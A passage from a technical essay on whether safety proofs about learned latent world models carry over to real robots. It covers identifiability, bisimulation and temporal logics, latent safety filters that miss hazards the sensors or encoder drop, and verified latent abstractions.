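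Results for robot arms are better. *ROPES* (2025), an intervention-based method for finding joint angles from pictures, had an MCC of at least 0.94 on three joints seen by one camera. With two cameras it separated all six joints, though two of them less well. The joint angles were independent, so correlation did not inflate these scores. In similar work on their simulated arm, Acartürk and colleagues grouped each normal picture with others in which they had reset one joint at a time. These pictures have no flicker and closely resemble matching views, so the task is much easier than with the tunnel. Zheng and colleagues have not yet tested DSReg on a physical robot either.

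### Checks without the true latents

The engineers with the filmed arm may have no true joint angles to compare with. They can still look for signs of failure.

One option is to train the model several times and compare the runs, using one run's variables as the "truth" for another. A high R² with a low MCC means the runs agree up to a linear map but mix the latents differently. On the tunnel's real images, the five conflicting graphs would have revealed the failure without labels. But disagreement can also come from poor training, as in the experiments of Locatello and colleagues.

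Agreement between runs is weaker evidence, because every run can make the same mistake. On the simulated tunnel data, all five graphs were exactly two errors from the true graph. Since the researchers had given each graph the correct number of arrows, each must have had one arrow reversed or in the wrong place. An engineer who saw only that the runs agreed could easily have trusted the graph.

Engineers can also hold out some interventions, such as a new spring or an unfamiliar pattern of motor commands, and check whether the model predicts the outcome. Yao and colleagues, who proposed T-MEX, call a latent causal model true if it agrees with randomised experiments. A failed prediction shows that the model cannot be trusted for that intervention. Successful predictions support the model only for the interventions tried, and they do not determine its latent coordinates. For example, a LeJEPA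 model can predict the effect of every motor command perfectly even if its latent variables are a rotation of the joint angles.

A sensor kept out of training gives more direct evidence. The engineers could fit an angle sensor to the elbow for a day and compare its readings with each learned variable. In the tunnel, a comparison with the angle sensors would have shown that the image encoder had lost the polarizer angles. The elbow comparison does not test other latents or conditions that did not occur that day. If the joints move together, a learned variable can match the elbow sensor while partly following the shoulder, so the engineers should also move the shoulder with the elbow fixed. Sensors also have faults; at some settings, the tunnel's angle sensors reach their maximum reading before the polarizers reach the end of their range.

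Some of a theorem's assumptions can be tested. Comparing two photographs taken with identical inputs would have revealed the tunnel's noise before any training. For LeJEPA, engineers can check whether the representation has the Gaussian distribution that the theorem requires. If an assumption is violated, the guarantee does not apply, but recovery may still succeed, as it did for the tunnel's colours.

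Other assumptions cannot be tested from the observations. Because of the Darmois construction, independent learned variables do not show that the true latents are independent. Pictures alone also cannot show that an intervention changed only the elbow, so the engineers have to establish that from their knowledge of the motors, belts and springs.

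## What verification needs beyond matching predictions

The engineers with the filmed arm might prove that the arm in their learned model never enters a dangerous pose, and conclude that the real arm never will either. The proof covers only the model, so the conclusion about the real arm needs separate justification.

### From the model to the machine

Let S be the set of models consistent with the data and the engineers' assumptions. With unlimited data and perfect training, S contains the learned model and every other model in the assumed family that makes the same predictions under the stated data regime. If the assumptions are correct, one of these models describes the real machine, but the data cannot show which.

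A property that holds for every model in S must hold for the machine. But a property proved for the learned model might fail for another model in S. If that other model were the true description of the machine, the engineers would have collected the same data, trained the same model and written the same proof, and their conclusion about the machine would be false. A proof about the learned model therefore justifies a claim about the machine only if the property holds for every model in S.

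This transfer criterion is Xi and Bloem-Reddy's test for an identifiable task, applied to the question "is the machine safe?" Kori and Russo likewise argue that a world model needs only the weakest equivalence that preserves its intended use. They add that any relabelling must be the same in every part of the model. In their example, a robot pushes a red block and a blue block. A model can store each block in the other's slot without harm if the actions and goals use the same swap. If the safety specification doesn't use it too, a proof that the red block stays on the table actually applies to the blue block.

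### Which properties survive which ambiguities

A claim about observations alone does not require recovering any latents. If the data include an alarm, every model in S gives the same probability to "the alarm sounds within ten steps", as long as the machine keeps running under the regime that produced the data.

Verifying claims about the pose requires more. Suppose the model recovers the latents up to a rotation or reflection. A tray of glasses stands where the arm would be at rest, so every pose in a ball of radius r around the origin is unsafe. Rotations and reflections preserve distance from the origin, so a proof that the model avoids this ball transfers to the real pose. The proof would not transfer under an unknown affine map, which could stretch the ball into an ellipse. If the tray stands somewhere else, one picture of the arm at that pose gives the centre of the ball in the learned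 coordinates.

Even the spiral map leaves the ball around the origin unchanged, because it scrambles the coordinates but keeps each point's distance from the origin. Whether a proof transfers therefore depends on the property being proved as well as on how well the model recovers the latent states.

If the learned state is a rotation of the real one, the elbow's 120-degree limit is no longer a limit on a single coordinate. Even if each learned coordinate matches one real variable, the engineers still need labels to identify the elbow's coordinate, its sign and its scale. Suppose they photograph the arm with the elbow at 90 degrees and again at 120 degrees, without moving the shoulder. If the learned state goes from (0.7, 0.4) to (0.7, 0.1), the second coordinate represents the elbow, its value falls as the elbow bends, and the limit is 0.1. The proof then has to show that this coordinate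 never drops below 0.1. Two photographs do not determine the rest of the scale, which may be nonlinear, so a limit on the elbow's speed in degrees per second would need many more.

Without such labels, engineers can sometimes prove a stronger property that carries over to the true state. Suppose the model recovers the angles up to a rotation, in units of their standard deviations, and the elbow's limit is 2 units from its mean. If the learned state never goes more than 2 units from the origin, neither does the true state, so neither joint can exceed 2, whatever the rotation. However, this condition also rules out some safe poses. With both joints at 1.8, for example, the arm is within the limit, but its state is about 2.5 units from the origin.

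To verify claims about untried actions, the engineers also need to know what those actions do. If the data come from a controller that always applies the same feedback rule, S contains models with very different motors. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (Delgrange, 2026) describes a delivery robot that learns mainly in a warehouse's main corridor and then discovers a shortcut. Its model predicts that the shortcut is safe, but the robot has rarely been there and has never encountered the forklifts that use it.

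Safe policy improvement methods, which Delgrange proposes to build on, come close to applying the transfer criterion directly. They keep a set of world models consistent with the data and accept a new policy only if they can certify an improvement under every model in the set. But they need a lot of data and do not scale to large or continuous state spaces.

### Two chains with the same observations

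A property can fail to transfer even if it is stated without coordinates and the machine takes no actions. Consider two Markov chains whose observations are the labels "start", "middle", "safe" and "unsafe".

- In chain 1, the start state leads to a single middle state, which leads to a safe or an unsafe state with probability 0.5 each.
- In chain 2, the start state leads to middle state A or middle state B with probability 0.5 each. A always leads to a safe state and B always leads to an unsafe one.

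Both chains produce "start, middle, safe" half the time and "start, middle, unsafe" the other half. They differ on the property "the next state never has a risk above 0.5", where a state's risk is the probability that the step after it is unsafe. Chain 1 satisfies this property because its middle state has a risk of exactly 0.5, but chain 2 violates it because B has a risk of 1. If S contains both chains, proving the property for chain 1 does not establish whether it holds for the machine.

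Both chains have the same overall chance of an accident. But an inspection halfway through could find a fault only in chain 2, as with the machine that is already cracked and the one that may crack later.

Engineers write such properties in formal languages called temporal logics, which make the distinction precise. Linear temporal logic (LTL) describes single runs, using words such as "next", "always", "eventually" and "until". For example, "every alarm is eventually followed by a stop" is an LTL property, and a Markov chain gives it a probability. Two chains are trace equivalent if they give every finite sequence of labels the same probability. These probabilities determine the probability of every LTL property, so trace-equivalent chains give every LTL property the same probability.

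Probabilistic computation tree logic (PCTL) describes states, and it allows one probability bound inside another. In PCTL the property of the two chains is

P≥1 [ next P≤0.5 [ next unsafe ] ].

The inner part picks out the states with a risk of at most 0.5, and the outer part requires the next state to be one of them with probability 1. The two chains show that trace equivalence does not preserve PCTL. Probabilistic bisimulation preserves both logics. It groups states only if they have the same labels and the same chance of entering each group.

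The proof for PCTL starts with the innermost parts of a formula and works outwards. Bisimilar states agree on plain labels. If they also agree on some formula, the states that satisfy it form a union of whole groups of bisimilar states. Two bisimilar states have the same probability of entering any given group, so they have the same chance of satisfying the formula at the next step and agree on whether that chance meets any given bound. A similar argument covers "until". The converse holds for finite chains: two states that agree on every PCTL formula are bisimilar, so no weaker relation preserves the whole logic. But bisimulation only takes into account the labels it is given, so a lamp that the labels omit can still disappear from the model.

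Restating the property can avoid the problem. For example, "No sequence of observations ever raises the risk of an unsafe next step above 0.5" is true of both chains because it depends only on predictions. This version suits a controller that sees only the observations, but it cannot show whether an inspection would help.

### When matching predictions are enough

A good objection to asking for more than prediction applies when the hazard is itself observable, such as a collision that triggers a sensor. If the model's predictions also match the machine's observable behavior under every policy, then according to the objection nothing more is needed, even if the latents are a scrambled version of the real states.

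Under those conditions the objection is correct. The probability of any record of actions and observations is the probability of the policy's choices, which the engineers know, multiplied by the probability of the observations given the actions, which is the same for the model and the machine. Every policy that uses only past observations and actions therefore causes collisions equally often in both. This includes controllers that use a learned encoder, since the encoder's output is also a function of the observations. Engineers who can add a sensor for the hazard and state the property in terms of its readings should usually do so.

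The objection still holds when the predictions are slightly wrong, provided the errors are small enough. Nearly equal predictions limit the error in the probability of any observable event, even though they don't guarantee similar representations. By Pinsker's inequality, the model's probability for an event differs from the real one by at most √(K/2), where K is the KL divergence between the two distributions over whole recordings. If the divergence is 0.0002 per step, a recording of 100 steps has K = 0.02, and the bound is 0.1. A proof that fewer than one in 1,000 of the model's runs end in a collision then guarantees only that at most about one in ten real runs do, so the predictions have to match extremely well to verify that accidents are rare.

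Ordinary training data also falls far short of establishing that a model's predictions match under every policy. The predictions must also be about the observations. A model that predicts only its own internal codes, as a JEPA does, can match those codes perfectly while leaving out a hazard. Research on latent safety filters includes examples of hazards that the sensors do not show and hazards that the encoder drops.

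### Hazards that the camera does not show

A latent safety filter uses a world model's latent state to check each action a robot proposes, and switches to a backup action if it predicts a failure. In *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?*, Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025) tested such filters on a real robot arm that held a pan of wax over a hotplate. The filter had to lift the pan before the wax passed 72°C. A filter with colour and infrared cameras did so in all 20 trials. A filter with only the colour camera left the pan on the hotplate in 85% of them.

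A hot pan and a cooler one can look the same in a colour picture, so the observation map is not invertible and the transfer criterion fails for any limit on temperature. Kim and colleagues estimate that a colour picture removes only 22% of the uncertainty about whether the wax is too hot, while an infrared picture removes 80%. The gap is smaller in ordinary accuracy, at 87% for colour and 97% for infrared, because a classifier can score well by usually answering "safe". If overheated and safe pictures count equally, accuracy is 63% for colour and 98% for infrared.

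In another experiment, the arm tilted an opaque bottle that was either empty or full of rice. The camera showed a spill clearly once it happened, but couldn't show beforehand whether the bottle contained anything. The model with only a camera gave a spill a probability below 0.2 for more than half of the movements that caused one. With a touch sensor on the gripper, the model made this mistake only once.

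Kim and colleagues found a partial remedy for each problem. For the wax, they trained a model to reconstruct both colour and infrared pictures from colour pictures alone. The resulting filter lifted the pan in all 20 trials. It could detect the temperature no better than before, but the model seems to have learned that lifting the pan reduces the danger. The filter compensated by acting early, at widely varying temperatures. On an infrared brightness scale with the limit at 0.75, it lifted the pan at 0.52 on average, compared with 0.70 for the filter that had an infrared camera.

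For the rice, conformal calibration set the filter's threshold from past failures so that new failures of the same kind would get through only at a chosen rate. With a target of 12%, the filters with and without touch both let 14% of full bottles spill. But the filter with touch let the arm tilt an empty bottle in 60% of trials, and the filter without touch in only 18%. Calibration added no information about the bottle, so it made the robot without touch safer by making it refuse most harmless movements.

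*Distilling Privileged Control Barrier Functions into RGB-Only Safety Filters* (2026) describes the same limit for a wheeled robot that shares a space with a walking person. The paper trains a camera-only filter to imitate one that receives the full state in a simulation. The imitation can succeed only if the original filter's decisions depend on what a few recent frames show, such as the person's position and movement while in view.

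### Information that the encoder discards

An encoder may drop a hazard that the sensors show. *Latent Safety Filters* (Mootz, Nili Ahmadabadi and Akhavian, 2026) constructs a system with a visible coordinate x₁ and a hidden coordinate x₂. In one version, x₁ stays at 0.5 and x₂ changes at the rate 0.5 − a·x₂. The true safety level is 1 − x₁ − x₂/2, with negative values meaning danger. The encoder keeps only x₁. The latent model predicts x₁ exactly, but the filter computes a safety level of 1 − x₁ = 0.5 regardless of x₂.

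The true level depends on a, which the latent signals do not reveal. Suppose x₂ starts no higher than 0.8. If a = 0.8, x₂ never exceeds 0.8, and the true level stays at or above 0.1. If a = 0.25, x₂ approaches 2 and the true level falls to −0.5. If a is negative, x₂ can grow without limit. No check on the latent state and actions can detect the danger, because a safe run and an unsafe run can produce identical latent records.

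The same thing can happen with a cartpole. Suppose the encoder keeps only the pole's angle and angular speed. Without friction, the pole's motion depends on these and the force applied to the cart, but not on the cart's position, so the latent model can be exact. Mootz and colleagues simulated two runs with identical latent histories in which the carts ran off opposite ends of the track, one after 1.8 seconds and the other after 9 seconds.

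When the hidden part of the state is better behaved, they prove a bound. Let φ be the safety level that the filter computes and h the true level. All the real states that share one code form a fibre. The fibre defect D is the largest drop in h from a chosen reference state to any other reachable state on the same fibre. If φ does not exceed h at the reference states, then

h ≥ φ − D and φ ≥ −Lγ/α.

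Here γ is the error of the latent model, L is the steepest slope of φ, and α is a setting that controls how quickly the filter lets φ approach zero. A filter keeps the real system safe if it enforces a stricter limit, with both margins added, and can still meet that limit. For linear systems whose visible part stays bounded, D is finite if every hidden motion either dies out or does not affect safety. If a growing hidden motion affects safety, no proof based on the latent state can transfer to the real system, under mild conditions.

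In an experiment by Mootz and colleagues, a low model error did not indicate a small fibre defect. They trained 30 pairs of cartpole encoders on the full physical state, and one encoder in each pair also had to make the cart's position readable from its code. The encoders with this extra requirement had a slightly higher average model error than the ordinary ones (1.29 against 0.96), but a much lower median estimated fibre defect (0.03 against 0.80). The estimated bound left some room for a safety proof for 29 of these 30 encoders, but for none of the ordinary encoders that kept the cart on the track. All but one of the 60 encoders kept it there, so the two groups differed in what the engineers could prove rather than in how the cart behaved. The estimates came from sampled states, so they are not proofs.

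In *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*, Mootz, Amani and Akhavian (2026) ask where safety labels should enter the training. In their simulation, a planner pushes a ball through a maze in which a block's position varies. The camera shows the block, but the sensors for the ball's position and speed do not. They compared three designs, each calibrated to let through about 2% of hazardous actions. "Overlap" is the share of safe cases that the latent space groups with at least one hazardous case. A filter that makes one decision per group must block at least this share of safe cases to stop every hazard in the data.

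| Where the safety labels enter | Overlap | Block hazards let through | Safe actions blocked | Goals reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A classifier on top of an unchanged world model | 96–97% | 15% | 30% | 39% |
| The world model's own training | 94–96% | 12% | 32% | 32% |
| A separate safety encoder | 44–46% | 3% | 16% | 72% |

The unchanged world model did not represent the block at all. When Mootz and colleagues moved only the block, so that the same action was hazardous in one scene and safe in the other, the classifier made the same decision for both scenes in all 600 pairs. The filter still met its overall target of 2%, because walls caused most of the hazards. A filter can therefore meet a guarantee about the average hazard while failing much more often on one kind.

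The separate encoder let the planner reach as many goals as it did without a filter, and cut collisions with the block from 11% of runs to 1%. The other two filters allowed fewer collisions with walls (1% or less, against 6% with the separate encoder), but they often stopped the ball altogether. These results come from one maze and one world model. The calibration used random actions, so its guarantee does not extend to the actions a planner chooses. A separate encoder can recover information that the world model dropped, but it would not have helped with the wax, because the colour camera never recorded the temperature.

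### Verified latent abstractions

Some researchers have verified properties of learned latent models and calculated how far the results carry over to the original system. In *Wasserstein Auto-encoded MDPs*, Delgrange, Nowé and Pérez (2023) start with a trained policy for a simulated task, then learn a small latent model with finitely many states and a simplified policy that runs on it. The encoder copies labels such as "unsafe" directly into a reserved part of each state's binary code. States with different labels therefore never share a code, and nobody has to work out afterwards which latent variable means "unsafe".

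The guarantee is an approximate form of bisimulation. Let L_R be the average error in the latent model's rewards, and L_P the average distance between its predicted next states and the real ones. The average bisimulation distance between a real state and its code is then at most

(L_R + γL_P)/(1 − γ),

where γ is now the discount factor. Both averages are over the states that the simplified policy visits in the long run. The guarantee does not cover the original policy, and it allows large errors in states that the simplified policy rarely visits. Accidents often happen in just such states. For two particular states that share a code, the bound grows by a factor of 1/ξ(s) + 1/ξ(t), where ξ is the share of time spent in each. If the policy spends 1% of its time in each state, the factor is 200.

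Delgrange and colleagues verified five standard control tasks using latent models with 512 to 16,384 states. The computed chance of failure was 3.2% for balancing a pole, 7.0% for landing a spacecraft, and between 0 and 3.5% for the other three tasks. These probabilities are discounted with γ = 0.99, so a failure at step 100 counts 37% as much as an immediate one.

With the published error estimates, the bound is about 40 for the pole and 15 for the spacecraft, the lowest of the five. Two probabilities can't differ by more than 1, so at this discount factor the bound guarantees nothing about the chance of failure. The models may still be good, since the average return in the real task differed from the latent model's by between 0.04 and 4.3 on a scale spanning 100. But that evidence comes from test runs, and the proof covers only the latent model.

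These encoders also received the physical state directly, which avoids the problem of an unknown observation map. *The Wasserstein Believer* (Avalos, Delgrange and colleagues, 2023) extends the approach to agents that see only observations. The model learns to update a belief about the latent state, with proven guarantees on the quality of these beliefs. However, the method assumes that the true state is available during training, from a simulator's memory or from extra sensors in a laboratory. Researchers in identifiability theory try to do without that information. Engineers who can measure the true state during training should use it, because it removes most of the ambiguity.

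### What a safety specification asks of the model

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) sets out a general plan for safety proofs about AI systems. The plan has three parts: a world model, a safety specification and a verifier that shows how far the AI system meets the specification in the world model. The world model must describe the state in enough detail to express the specification and cover every future effect relevant to it. The specification may refer to quantities that nobody observes, such as harm. Such a specification needs latents with a known meaning, which accurate predictions of sensor readings don't guarantee.

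The proposal ranks world models by how much safety they would provide. A trained black-box simulator is at level 1, and causal models that human experts have fully audited are at level 3. Level 4 is formally verified "sound abstractions" of physical laws. In a sound abstraction, every step the real system can take has a counterpart in the model, though the model may also allow steps the real system cannot take. A proof that the model never reaches a dangerous state therefore also holds for the real system, even though the two do not match exactly. At level 5 there is no world model, and the specification must hold in every possible world, which is the transfer criterion with the largest possible set S.

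The plan also allows a probability distribution over world models instead of a single model. This handles ordinary uncertainty well, but it cannot decide between models that make the same predictions. If we start by giving each of the two chains a probability of 0.5, the probabilities will still be 0.5 after any amount of data, because both chains predict every observation equally well. The resulting guarantee therefore depends on the initial probabilities, no matter how much data or computing power we add.

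Engineers do not have to recover everything in the scene, however. *From Generalist to Specialist Representation* (Zheng, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a separate work from DSReg, aims to recover only the latents that matter for a given task. It assumes that the observation map is smooth and invertible, and that each task has an observed variable that depends on some of the latents. Without further restrictions, a learned model links each task to at least as many latents as matter for it, and may mix relevant latents with irrelevant ones. If training also penalises the number of links, the learned variables for a task are an invertible function of the relevant latents alone. The theorem does not require interventions, temporal structure or a particular form for the distributions.

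It does require the task to depend on its latents in sufficiently varied ways. Otherwise the sparsest model may use the wrong variables, which is also why the theorem of Cheng and colleagues has a similar requirement. In simulations where a fifth of the latents were relevant, the learned variables captured most of the information about those latents and little about the rest.

For verification, the safety specification can serve as the task. The learned variables then keep everything the specification depends on, so a safe state and an unsafe one never have the same learned values, and the fibre defect is zero. If the specification depends on the elbow alone, the result is as good as componentwise recovery, but if it depends on both joints, the variables may mix and warp them in any invertible way. The engineers still have to use labelled examples to find the boundary of the unsafe region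 in the learned coordinates, and the theorem does not limit how irregular that boundary can be between those examples.
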